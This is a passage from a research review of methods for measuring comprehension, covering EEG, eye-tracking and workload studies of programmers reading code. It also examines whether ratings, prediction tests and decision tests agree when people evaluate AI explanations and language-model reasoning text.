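Researchers who distrust people's opinions of their own understanding can record physical signals instead. According to Wyrich, code comprehension studies were already using eye tracking two decades ago, and the number of brain-imaging studies is now growing. These signals mostly reflect *workload*, the mental effort a task demands, though many researchers call them objective measures of comprehension. A person can understand something with little effort, or work hard and still not understand it.

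### How a recording becomes a number

An eye tracker records *fixations*, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Researchers usually interpret long fixations and frequent *revisits* to the same piece of code as signs of effort, but the number of revisits depends on how a revisit is defined. In *NRevisit*, Hao, Durães and colleagues (2025) tracked 35 programmers as they read four Java programs. For a sorting program, they found an average of 134 revisits when they counted every new long look at a section, and 46 when they counted only returns from another section.

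*Electroencephalography* (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. Software splits the signal into frequency bands, such as theta (about 4 to 8 cycles per second) and alpha (about 8 to 13). One common score compares the power of a band during a task with its power during a rest just before:

change in power = (power during task − power during rest) ÷ power during rest × 100%

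Alpha power tends to fall during demanding work, so a larger fall suggests more effort. A fall from 10 units to 6.5, for example, is a change of −35 percent.

Researchers disagree about whether theta power rises or falls with effort. *Identifying program confusion using electroencephalogram measurements* (Yeh, Yan and colleagues, 2021) treats a fall as a sign of effort, while *Can EEG Be Adopted as a Neuroscience Reference for Assessing Software Programmers’ Cognitive Load?* (Medeiros, Couceiro and colleagues, 2021) associates effort with a rise. The two teams could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same theta recording. The choice of baseline also matters. Yeh's participants rested for ten seconds before each snippet, while Hao's read a fairy tale before each program.

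Two other methods measure blood oxygen. In *functional magnetic resonance imaging* (fMRI), the person lies in a scanner. In *functional near-infrared spectroscopy* (fNIRS), they wear a headband that shines light through the forehead and detects how much comes back. Blood absorbs this light differently depending on how much oxygen it carries. Blood oxygen takes about six seconds to respond to brain activity, so researchers have to correct for the delay before matching the measurements to the line of code a person was reading.

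The *detection-response task* measures workload through behaviour. A small motor attached to the body vibrates every three to five seconds, and the person presses a button when they feel it. The more attention the main task takes, the more slowly they react. Researchers have mostly used this task to study distraction in drivers. The standard questionnaire for workload is the *NASA Task Load Index* (NASA-TLX), on which people rate factors such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration.

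### Effort with and without success

Harder code usually demands more effort, but only if readers notice the difficulty and keep trying. The same level of effort can therefore accompany success or failure:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | The code is easy, or the reader has mastered it | The reader gave up, or missed the difficulty |
| High effort | The reader worked it out | The reader struggled and failed |

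In Yeh and colleagues' experiment, students sometimes gave wrong answers with little effort. The researchers studied "atoms of confusion", small patterns in the programming language C that programmers often misread. Students predicted the output of 24 snippets while wearing an EEG headset. Half the snippets contained one of six such patterns, and the other half did the same thing in clearer code. The analysis covered ten students.

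The students got about 15 percent of the confusing snippets right, compared with 80 percent of the clear ones. Yet their alpha power fell by almost the same amount for both, 32 and 31 percent. *Detecting and comparing brain activity in short program comprehension using EEG* (Yeh, Gopstein and colleagues, 2017) had found differences between confusing and clear code in an earlier experiment with eight people, but the later experiment found none overall.

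One of the six patterns looks like this:

```c
int V1 = 013;
printf("%d", V1);
```

In C, a number that starts with 0 is in base 8, so this code prints 11. A reader who doesn't know the rule will probably answer 13 without any extra effort. No student got a snippet of this kind right, while 90 percent of their answers to the clear versions were correct. The EEG showed no significant difference in effort between the two versions. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the students may not have noticed anything unusual. But the students' ratings suggest that some did, because they found the confusing versions slightly harder and were less confident in their answers.

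For another pattern, a researcher with only the EEG data would have judged the confusing version easier to understand than the clear one. The confusing version stored a number in a variable too small to hold it, so C kept only the remainder after division by 256. The clear version spelled out that division. Students took about 38 seconds on the clear version and got 85 percent right, but took only 19 seconds on the confusing one and got 25 percent right. The EEG showed significantly more effort for the clear version, presumably because students saw that they had to do a calculation.

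### How closely signals match other measures

The ten students' EEG scores correlated strongly with the time they took, with absolute correlations of 0.65 to 0.89 depending on the frequency band and brain region. Absolute correlations with accuracy were all below 0.4. Those with rated difficulty and confidence reached 0.52 and 0.53, but none were significant. With ten people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant, so EEG and ratings could still be fairly strongly linked. Across individual answers, time and accuracy were almost uncorrelated (−0.06).

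In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical and Structural Inconsistencies on Developers’ Cognitive Load*, Fakhoury, Roy and colleagues (2020) combined fNIRS with eye tracking while 25 students looked for bugs. Some of the code had misleading names or comments, such as a method named as if it returned a collection when it returns a single object. Other code was poorly structured. Both problems made students slower and less successful, but only the misleading wording detectably increased workload. Self-rated difficulty, fNIRS workload and fixation length did not correlate with one another.

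These appear to be the two studies with brain or eye signals that Muñoz Barón and colleagues counted as evidence that comprehension measures don't correlate. Both were small. A larger study, *Toward an Objective Measure of Developers' Cognitive Activities* (Sharafi, Huang and colleagues, 2021), used fMRI, fNIRS and eye tracking with 112 students across two experiments.

In *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* (Peitek, Bergum and colleagues, 2022), 37 programmers read up to 32 Java snippets while researchers recorded their EEG and eye movements. Participants pressed a button when they thought they had understood a snippet, then saw an input and chose the output from four options. The researchers scored each person by correct answers per minute and correlated this score with the other measures:

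| Measure | Correlation with correct answers per minute |
|---|---|
| Average EEG workload | −0.09 |
| Average length of fixations | −0.14 |
| Chance of looking at the same word or symbol again | −0.37 |
| Years of programming | 0.15 |
| Self-rated skill compared with peers | 0.59 |

A correlation of −0.09 is very weak evidence for Peitek and colleagues' conclusion that better programmers read with less mental effort. Their finding that the best third differed from the worst third in several EEG bands is somewhat better support. The highest correlation in the table is with people's ratings of their own skill, so that one question would have predicted the scores better than EEG did. This does not contradict the evidence that people misjudge how well they understand a particular snippet, because here they were rating their general skill.

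Brain signals can also help explain what makes code demanding. In *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*, Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggested that the Cognitive Complexity metric might reflect mental effort, since it correlated with time and ratings but not with accuracy. *Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics* (Peitek, Apel and colleagues, 2021), an fMRI study of 19 programmers, found that a range of complexity metrics explained brain activity only to a limited degree. Longer code demanded more attention, and code with a larger vocabulary put more strain on working memory.

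Combining EEG with eye tracking can show where in the code people have difficulty. *Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity* (2024) reports a stronger brain response about 0.4 to 0.7 seconds after people first looked at a confusing piece of code. They also took longer on confusing snippets (12.2 seconds, compared with 11.2) and rated fewer of them as easy. In this study, the brain signal, time and ratings agreed, at least on average.

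### When the agreement is partly built in

Some studies report much closer agreement between signals and other measures. Medeiros and colleagues had 26 programmers read three Java programs of 13, 47 and 49 lines. According to a standard complexity metric, the third program was far more complex than the second. The researchers trained a classifier to tell from the EEG whether a person was reading ordinary text or one of the three programs. It was right 75 percent of the time but could not reliably tell the second program from the third. The participants' own ratings of mental effort also levelled off after the first program.

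So EEG and self-ratings agreed, and both differed from the metric. But this agreement comes from only three programs, which everyone read in the same order. The second and third programs were almost equally long, and both measures may have reflected only length. When the researchers merged these two programs into one category, the classifier's accuracy rose to 96.5 percent. They decided to merge them after seeing the first results, so the figure is probably too high.

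Medeiros and colleagues also excluded three people who looked away from the code more than 90 percent of the time. Without the eye tracker, the researchers might have mistaken any low workload in these people for mastery.

In Hao and colleagues' study, the number of revisits to a section of code correlated with EEG workload at 0.91 to 0.99. These correlations were calculated from averages over all 35 programmers, which reduces random error. More importantly, the researchers added up the workload from every visit to a section, so sections with more visits tended to have higher totals. If every visit took the same effort, the correlation would be perfect even if no section was harder to understand than another.

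The same group treats EEG workload as the "ground truth" for how hard code is to understand. *On the accuracy of code complexity metrics* (Hao, Hijazi and colleagues, 2023) likewise uses it as the reference for judging complexity metrics. EEG workload is a reasonable measure of effort, but people can completely misunderstand code that takes them little effort, as the base-8 example shows.

### Reading code with an AI assistant

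An AI assistant could make code easier to understand while giving the reader more to do. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, tested this with 20 computer science students and six Java snippets, two each of about 30, 45 and 70 lines. For one snippet of each length, students could use a second screen to ask the chatbot Gemini about the code. They had up to four, five or six minutes to read each snippet, depending on its length, and then answered four multiple-choice questions without the chatbot. The code stayed visible, but the time limit was short enough to discourage rereading.

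Students did the detection-response task throughout, with a vibrating motor on the shoulder or arm and a button on the thumb. After each quiz, they filled in the NASA-TLX and rated how difficult the task had been.

| Measure | With the chatbot, compared with no chatbot |
|---|---|
| Reaction time overall | 11.2% slower |
| Reaction time while reading | 12.7% slower |
| Reaction time during the quiz | 6.9% slower |
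| NASA-TLX workload | no significant difference |
| Rated difficulty | no significant difference |
| Average quiz score, out of 4 | 3.22, compared with 3.23 |

White and colleagues conclude that the chatbot increased students' workload without their noticing. Typing does not explain the slower reactions, because the researchers excluded the periods when students were typing. The effect was similar for students with more and less Java experience.

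The slower reactions are better established than the claim that students did not notice the extra work. The study measured 8,048 reactions but collected only 120 sets of ratings, so it could easily have missed a modest rise in rated workload. Students also gave one rating after the quiz, when they had gone several minutes without the chatbot in both conditions. They did not rate the tasks with the chatbot as significantly easier, although the paper's title includes the words "Feeling Easier".

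Even the effect on reaction times may be less certain than it looks, because the statistical model allowed for differences in students' overall speed but not in how much the chatbot slowed each of them down.

The slower reactions have several possible explanations. White and colleagues think that students had to manage the chatbot as well as understand the code. They had to write questions, switch between screens and check the answers, and several said afterwards that they had compared the chatbot's account with their own reading. This added load may have had nothing to do with how well they understood the code, since chatting about an unrelated topic while reading would probably slow their reactions too.

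That explanation works less well for the quiz, when students no longer had the chatbot. White and colleagues suggest that the chatbot had left students with a weaker mental model of the code, so they had to work harder to answer. About a quarter of participants described letting its explanations replace their own reading. But students may also have been tired from the extra work, or still thinking about what the chatbot had told them.

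The extra effort might have been useful, since the work of checking an explanation against code could help a person remember the code. White and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but their quiz could not test it well. Students got all four questions right on about half the tasks, so a ceiling effect could have hidden either a benefit or a loss.

### Why workload ratings and performance diverge

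White and colleagues see their result as an example of a pattern the psychologists Yei-Yu Yeh and Christopher Wickens described in *Dissociation of performance and subjective measures of workload* (1988). According to Yeh and Wickens, people have several kinds of mental resources, and two tasks interfere most when they need the same kind. Performance depends on how much of these resources a person invests, how efficiently the person uses them and how much the tasks compete. Workload ratings mainly follow the total amount invested and the demands on working memory.

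Performance and reported workload can change independently. Someone who tries harder may perform better but report a higher workload. Someone who does two tasks at once may perform well on both if they use different mental resources, but still find it tiring because keeping track of both burdens working memory. If the tasks compete for the same resource, performance can suffer even though the person's total effort hardly changes.

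White's result fits the last case best. Pressing the button is a task, and reading a chatbot's answers may compete with it for attention. But if students were also dividing their attention between the code and the chatbot, the theory predicts they would report a higher workload. So either the questionnaires missed a real increase, or the slower reactions reflect competition for attention more than total effort. Adding a measure of effort that requires no response, such as EEG, could help separate these explanations.

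### Signals from people reading AI explanations

Physiological studies of AI explanations are rare. The experiments by Lage, Shymanski, Truss, Naveed and their colleagues all used some combination of times, answers and ratings. White's experiment comes close, but the students in it read an AI system's explanations of the code rather than of its own decisions.

For a feature attribution, eye tracking could show which parts people read. Someone who never looks at the bar for existing debt can't have used it to predict the loan decision, but people may also look at the bar and misread it. Low workload, as measured by EEG or reaction times, would be as ambiguous as a quick answer. An explanation also gives people more to read, so workload may be higher than when they see the decision alone, even if the explanation helps them understand it.

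## Do tests of understanding AI explanations agree?

Researchers have to give the same people more than one test to find out whether tests of understanding agree, but few studies of AI explanations do this. Those that do mostly find that people's ratings agree closely with one another but only weakly with how well they can predict what an AI system will do. Two tests of performance can agree better than ratings and predictions do, though the evidence comes mainly from one study. Tests of the decisions people make with an AI system's help often give different results from these other tests, partly because people can decide well without understanding the system.

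### Predicting what the system will do

Baer and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence, from 200 people. Participants saw a jagged line and had to predict whether an AI system would label it A or B. Each line contained one added feature, a peak for class A or a valley for class B, which took up 15 percent of its length. The rest of the line was random and had peaks and valleys of a similar size, so people could not tell by eye which one mattered. A heatmap marked the part that determined the label but did not show what about that part mattered.

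Baer's team simulated the AI system and wrote its rule, so they knew which part of the line a faithful explanation should highlight. To make explanations less faithful, they shifted the highlighting sideways until only 85, 70 or 55 percent of it covered the real feature. Each participant saw explanations at one level of faithfulness. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the labels of 20 more without it. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the system used and rated five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale.

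| Faithfulness | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | People who stated the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

Guessing would give about 50 percent accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70 and 55 percent faithfulness than at 100 percent. The difference in accuracy between 100 and 85 percent faithfulness could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

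Baer and colleagues could rule out a drop of 10 points or more in participants' accuracy when the correctness of the explanations fell from 70 to 55 percent. They see this as a sign of a threshold beyond which further errors in an explanation make little difference. But with explanations that were 70 percent correct, participants' accuracy was only 4.4 points above guessing, so it had almost no room to fall.

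The averages also hide a split between participants. With fully faithful explanations, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many of the others did little better than guessing. At 70 and 55 percent faithfulness, nobody got more than 15 right. So less faithful explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the system.

### Predicting the system and stating its rule

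Only 12 of those 23 best predictors could state the rule. Nine named something else, such as the line's overall trend, and two reported no pattern. The two tests agreed much better for the 14 people who stated the rule, 12 of whom were also among the best predictors.

These counts give a correlation of 0.50 between passing one test and passing the other. The highest possible correlation was 0.68, because more people passed the prediction test than stated the rule. That is reasonably good agreement for two imperfect tests. Some people may have learned to recognise the right shapes without being able to describe them, and a few written sentences are hard to mark. The two coders initially agreed on 86.5 percent of the answers.

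The tests agreed less when the explanations were 85 percent faithful. Seventeen people stated the rule, but only eight of them predicted at least 16 labels correctly. Someone who knows to look for a peak or a valley can still predict the wrong label if the heatmap partly highlights the wrong place, so an unfaithful explanation can make two tests disagree even if both work properly.

### Do ratings track prediction only when explanations are faithful?

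Averaged across the four groups, the five ratings correlated with one another at 0.65 to 0.83, but with prediction accuracy at no more than 0.24. In the group given fully faithful explanations, Baer and colleagues found correlations with accuracy of 0.28 to 0.43. In the other groups the correlations were mostly near zero, although helpfulness ratings still correlated with accuracy at 0.25 in the 85 percent group and 0.22 in the 55 percent group. They conclude that ratings and accuracy correlated only when explanations were fully correct.

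A floor effect could produce much of this pattern. If everyone guesses on 20 two-choice questions, luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 11.2 percentage points. The actual standard deviations at 70 and 55 percent were barely higher. Kuder-Richardson formula 21, which compares the observed spread with the spread expected from luck, gives a rough estimate of the reliability of each group's scores.

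The table below also shows what would happen if ratings worked equally well in every group. Here, "equally well" means that a given difference in people's real ability to predict the system changes their ratings by the same amount in every group, and that the ratings are otherwise equally noisy.

| Faithfulness | Estimated reliability of accuracy | Expected correlation with ratings | Observed correlation with ratings |
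|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.85 | (starting point) | 0.28 to 0.43 |
| 85% | 0.67 | 0.17 to 0.27 | mostly near zero |
| 70% | 0.29 | 0.06 to 0.09 | near zero |
| 55% | 0.21 | 0.04 to 0.06 | mostly near zero |

At 70 and 55 percent, hardly anyone had learned to predict the system, so we should expect correlations near zero even if ratings worked as well as before. At 85 percent the correlations are lower than expected, but with 51 people, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.28. So the data do not establish that unfaithful explanations break the link between ratings and understanding.

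Floor effects cannot explain another result. Among people who saw fully faithful explanations, 59 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. The share was 40 percent when explanations were 70 percent faithful and 37 percent when they were 55 percent faithful. Many people who were close to guessing therefore believed they understood the system.

### Earlier and later comparisons with ratings

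Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had already compared ratings with prediction. They tested 32 students on two classifiers, one that labelled film reviews as positive or negative and one that labelled people as earning more than $50,000 a year or not. The students predicted each classifier's outputs before and after seeing one of five kinds of explanation. Half of the outputs were wrong, so nobody could do well just by giving the true answer.

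Besides forward simulation, the students took a *counterfactual simulation* test. They saw a case and its output, then predicted what the classifier would do with an edited version of the case. Explanations that showed a similar example raised accuracy by 9.5 points on the counterfactual test but lowered it by 2.6 points on forward simulation. The 2.6-point drop has a margin of error of almost 10 points, so the tests may disagree less than it seems. The tests also placed different demands on memory, since students could see the explanation during the counterfactual test but had to remember what they had learned from earlier examples during forward simulation.

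Students also rated on a seven-point scale how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". An explanation that combined several methods got the second-highest rating for the income classifier, 5.1, but improved accuracy by only 0.3 points. Across individual answers, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings predicted correct answers. A rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and 5.3 for incomes.

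That range includes zero, but it also includes a relationship strong enough to be useful. At the upper end, accuracy would be about 15 points higher for explanations rated 6 than for those rated 3, which is more than the largest improvement from any explanation in the study, 11 points. Hase and Bansal point out that their results do not rule out an association.

The relationship between confidence and accuracy may also depend on the kind of explanation. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people had to work out which goal an AI agent was pursuing. More confident people were more accurate with one method of explanation but less accurate with another, so a researcher who pooled the results could find no correlation. People's ratings of ease and understanding were similar for the two methods, although their accuracy differed by about 20 percent.

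### Several tests of the same system

Waterschoot and Tintarev (2025), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, gave 271 people three kinds of test. The participants learned how a system recommends a restaurant to five friends based on their ratings of ten restaurants. Depending on the group, the system chose the restaurant with the highest total rating, the one whose lowest rating was highest, or the one with the most ratings above 3. Each participant then answered two questions of each kind:

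| Test | Average accuracy | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the recommendation | 76% | about 53 seconds |
| Say which change would alter the recommendation | 53% | about 113 seconds |
| Say whether a recommendation is correct | 86% | about 38 seconds |

Part of the difference in accuracy comes from guessing. The last test had only two possible answers, while the others had at least four. If people who did not know the answer guessed among four options, about 68 percent knew it on the prediction test and 71 percent on the error test. The counterfactual test is still much harder, at 37 percent. Waterschoot and Tintarev suggest that people had to make several predictions in a row to answer it.

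A hard test and an easy one can rank people in the same order, so a difference in difficulty is not necessarily a disagreement. Waterschoot and Tintarev compare average scores rather than correlating each person's scores across tests. With two questions per test, those correlations would probably have been weak anyway.

Their results show how a designer's choice could depend on the measure. People were significantly more accurate with the "highest lowest rating" rule than with the "most ratings above 3" rule. But only the "highest total" rule had significantly higher self-ratings than "most ratings above 3". Both measures give a reason to replace "most ratings above 3", but they support different replacements. Self-ratings also fell after people took the tests, as in the study by Chromik and colleagues.

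Tests can also differ in whether they cover what an explanation shows or what it leaves out. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of an AI system that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants generally read the explanations correctly, but when they wanted information that an explanation did not contain, they often made assumptions and inferred an answer.

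An applicant may correctly see from a feature attribution that income barely mattered to a rejection, then conclude that a higher income would not have changed the decision. The attribution describes the role of income in this application and doesn't show what would happen at other incomes. A test that only required people to find the longest bar in an attribution chart would not detect this mistake. In an online study with 316 people, Xuan and colleagues tested both whether people read explanations correctly and whether they recognised conclusions that the explanations didn't support. A chatbot that pointed out the limits of an explanation and offered a more suitable one made people better at recognising unsupported conclusions.

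Some studies find that different measures improve together. In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let people ask a chatbot about explanations of image classifiers. On average, people who used the researchers' chatbot improved more than two comparison groups on tested comprehension, ratings, trust and choosing the best classifier from its explanations. However, each group had only 20 people, and averages can rise together even if different people improve on each measure. By contrast, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies whose results were often inconsistent across trust, usability, understanding and performance with AI.

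### Reading a language model's reasoning

Many language models now write out reasoning before they answer. This text looks like an explanation of how the model reached its answer, but readers may misjudge which parts of it affected that answer.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this with 80 people and simple arithmetic problems. They removed one sentence at a time from a model's reasoning and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted the removed sentence as an influence on it. Participants were shown how the later sentence would change without the influential sentence, and had to pick the influential sentence from four options.

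Participants were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and nobody reached 50 percent. Slower answers were no more accurate, and people's expectations of their own performance were unrelated to their scores (correlation −0.09). Random error probably cannot fully explain why expectations and scores were unrelated. The same formula as before gives the scores a reliability of at least 0.45, and after correcting for that, the correlation would still be no more than about 0.2, or slightly more if the expectations also contained random error.

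The overall figure combines quite different results for two models. People got 37.8 percent right for text by DeepSeek-R1 but only 20.9 percent for text by Qwen-3. The Qwen-3 score is below chance, which suggests that people were drawn towards wrong answers rather than guessing.

However, the test measures only whether people can tell which earlier sentence influenced a target sentence. In one problem, a man runs several 60-metre sprints, and the target sentence says that each sprint is 60 metres. Most readers would probably choose the earlier sentence that mentions this distance. The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because the model wrote something else when that sentence was missing. When the sentence with the distance was missing, the model could still find the number in the original problem. A reader can therefore follow the arithmetic and still fail the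 test. The low scores show that people are bad at guessing what shaped the model's text, not that they misunderstand its argument.

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked people only for ratings. Each group of 25 people read one of four texts: DeepSeek-R1's original reasoning, a summary of it, an explanation written afterwards, or a short, correct derivation produced by an algorithm. People rated their understanding of the original reasoning at 3.46 out of 5, compared with 4.56 for the algorithm's derivation, and found the original reasoning much more mentally demanding.

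Yet the original reasoning was the best training material for three of four smaller language models. What helped the models therefore differed from what people liked to read. We can't tell from this whether the ratings were accurate, because nobody tested what the readers had understood.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) combined ratings with a test. They showed people difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam, with an AI system's answer to each. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems. They judged whether each answer was right, then rated whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached it.

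When people called the model's reasoning helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers and judged 56 percent correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 36 percent and judged 67 percent correctly. But when explanations argued both for and against the answer, people were more accurate if they found them helpful, judging 64 percent correctly, compared with 51 percent if they did not.

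The link between helpfulness and acceptance is strong, but the differences in accuracy are less certain because each group had only 25 people, who each judged eight answers. People also rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called an explanation helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right.

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw reasoning text accepted 75 percent of the right answers, compared with 60 percent for people who saw no explanation. Both groups accepted 54 percent of the wrong answers. These results don't fully support the paper's conclusion that reasoning text makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The results for explanations that argued only for the answer fit that conclusion a little better, because people who saw them accepted 58 percent of the wrong answers.

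### How people can decide well without understanding

Judging an AI system's answer is different from predicting it. A loan officer may know exactly what a classifier will do and why, but not whether it is right. To decide well, the officer must also know enough about lending to recognise a bad decision, and act on that knowledge.

If there are only two options, the share of correct decisions depends on how people respond to right and wrong advice:

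correct decisions = share of advice that is right × share of right advice followed + share of advice that is wrong × share of wrong advice rejected

In this invented example, three loan officers each see 100 decisions by a classifier that is right 80 times:

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every decision | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 |
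| Understands the classifier but not lending | 64 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 76 |
| Understands both | 76 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 88 |

The second officer has noticed that the classifier puts a lot of weight on late payments. She overrules it whenever late payments decided the outcome, but in many of those cases the classifier was right. She would do better than the first officer on any test of how the classifier works, yet she makes more mistakes than he does. He understands nothing about it and gets 80 percent right, though his accuracy would fall to 50 percent if the classifier were right only half the time.

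The officers in this example differ in *reliance*, meaning how far they follow the system's advice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes reliance, a behaviour, from trust, an attitude. The two can change separately. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used a tool that linked a language model's claims about research papers to the evidence for them. They reported trusting the model less than when they used an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly.

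### When prediction and preference fail to predict decisions

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether prediction tests and ratings can show which explanations lead to better decisions. Participants saw photos of meals. An AI system judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients, and it was right 75 percent of the time. One type of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the main ingredients the system had recognised.

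In one experiment, 183 people predicted the system's decision. In another, 102 different people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had the system's advice and explanations. Everyone who received explanations saw both types of explanation.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the system: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the system: would prefer for judging fat content | 62% | 38% |
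| Making decisions: accuracy when the system was right | 78% | 81% |
| Making decisions: accuracy when the system was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Making decisions: preferred overall | 37% | 63% |

The prediction test showed no difference between the explanations. In the decision test, people rejected wrong advice more often when they saw similar meals than when they saw a list of ingredients, but most preferred the list. A researcher who used only the prediction test would have missed this difference, and one who relied on these preferences would have chosen the explanation that was worse for catching errors.

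Most people in the prediction experiment said they would prefer the similar meals if they had to judge fat content, but most people who actually judged it preferred the ingredients. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

They think that people have to study the explanation to do the prediction test, whereas people making a decision can ignore it and follow the advice. A small interview study gives this idea some support. When 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar meals, as in the prediction experiment. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention to the explanations.

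The evidence against prediction tests is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Different people took the two tests, so the results cannot show whether people who predict well also decide well. The study compared only two types of explanation, and neither test found a significant difference in overall accuracy between them, so the tests agreed on that measure. Participants in the prediction test also knew the true fat content, so they could have scored 75 percent by always giving the true answer, without looking at the explanation. Hase and Bansal had avoided this problem by making half of the outputs wrong.

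The decision experiment also shows how much people can gain by following advice. Accuracy was 46 percent without the system, 68 percent with its advice alone and 74 percent with both advice and explanations. Someone who always followed the advice would have got 75 percent right. Explanations may have helped people recognise when to follow the system, but did not help them outperform it overall.

### An explanation that improves estimates but not prediction

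Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, gave the same people tests of estimation, prediction and reliance. Their 236 participants used an AI system that estimated house prices. One group got no explanations, one got feature attributions, and two got *counterfactual explanations*, which show how an input would have to change for the output to change. A *point* counterfactual gives one value, such as 120 square metres for a house to have been in a higher price range. An *interval* counterfactual gives a range, such as 115 to 130 square metres.

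Participants first estimated the true price of each house while seeing the system's estimate and explanation. They then saw new houses without either, estimated the true price, and predicted the system's estimate. Finally, they chose for each house whether to use the system's estimate or their own.

People who got intervals made better price estimates at first than people who got no explanation, and later relied on the system more often. But they were no better at predicting its output. The other explanations had no significant effect on any of these tests, though the types of explanation did not differ significantly from each other on the first price estimates.

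Röber and colleagues interpret the better price estimates as better understanding of the system. But participants could see the system's estimate when they made their own, so they may have just stayed closer to it. The prediction test measures understanding more directly, and it showed no benefit. The higher reliance at the end fits the idea that intervals made people follow the system more. Following it may have been sensible, because people tended to make larger errors when they relied on their own judgment.

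The effect on reliance disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about a house. People in every group then chose the system in more than half the cases. They may have relied on it because they knew too little to make their own estimate, regardless of which explanations they had seen earlier. A reliance score therefore also depends on how much people know about the case.

### Different tests for different purposes

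Prediction and decision tests can disagree without either being faulty, because they measure different abilities. An auditor who wants to know how a classifier will treat a new group of applicants needs to predict its output, while a loan officer needs to recognise its mistakes. In Speith and colleagues' terms, the prediction test measures predicting and the decision test partly measures assessing.

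Baer and colleagues defend prediction tests on similar grounds. They accept that good predictions may not lead to good decisions, but they consider prediction a minimal requirement because an explanation that cannot help people predict a system under controlled conditions is unlikely to improve their decisions in practice. Röber's results suggest an exception, since an explanation can improve people's estimates by encouraging them to follow a system that is usually better than they are. But this improvement depends on the system being good, and it offers little protection against the system's errors.

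The argument from different aims seems right about the tests themselves. But it does not justify using one test to draw conclusions about the other, such as recommending an explanation to loan officers because it helped people with forward simulation. It also does not explain the conflicting preferences in Buçinca's experiments, because both groups were asked which system they would rather use for the same job.

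### How the pattern compares with code

In studies of both code and AI explanations, people's ratings of their own understanding are somewhat informative but can't replace a test. Scalabrino and colleagues found that when people claimed to have understood some code, they failed a short test about three times in ten. Baer and colleagues found that more than a third of people who saw the least faithful explanations thought they understood a system they could hardly predict.

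Time and accuracy also disagree in both fields, though the evidence for AI explanations is limited. Levy and colleagues found no relationship between time and accuracy, but most of their participants scored near chance. In both fields, people can also do well on one kind of question and badly on another. Pennington's programmers initially knew more about the order of events in a program than about its purpose. Similarly, some of Baer's participants could predict labels without being able to state the rule.

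AI explanations add two causes of disagreement that are mostly absent from studies of code. The explanations can be unfaithful, and people who use an AI system can often copy its answer, whereas readers of code usually have to produce one themselves. Floor effects are also a bigger risk, because many tests have only two possible answers.

Several comparisons are still missing for AI explanations:

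| Pair of measures | Evidence from AI explanations |
|---|---|
| Ratings and prediction accuracy | weak to moderate correlations across people |
| Predicting a system and stating its rule | a correlation of 0.50 in one group of 51 people |
| Forward and counterfactual simulation | average scores, but no correlations across people |
| Prediction and decision quality | comparisons between groups, but no correlations across people |
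| Time and forward simulation accuracy | average times and scores, but no correlations across people |
| Brain or eye signals and prediction accuracy | no comparison in any of these studies |

Researchers could fill some of these gaps without running new experiments. Röber's participants both predicted what the system would do and estimated prices. Waterschoot's answered three kinds of question, and the researchers recorded how long they took. Correlating participants' scores across tests would show whether the same people do well on each test, but not whether the same explanations come out best. That would require comparing many explanations, and even Hase and Bansal compared only five.

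## Scoring explanations without human readers

Most benchmarks of AI explanations involve no human readers, because a computer can score thousands of explanations in the time it takes to recruit a few participants. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) found 362 publications that introduce or use such scores and sorted the scores into 41 groups. Many of the scores are supposed to measure faithfulness, which doesn't depend on what people understand. But some researchers also hope computed scores can replace user studies, which would work only if the scores predicted how well people do in those studies.

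### Deletion and overlap

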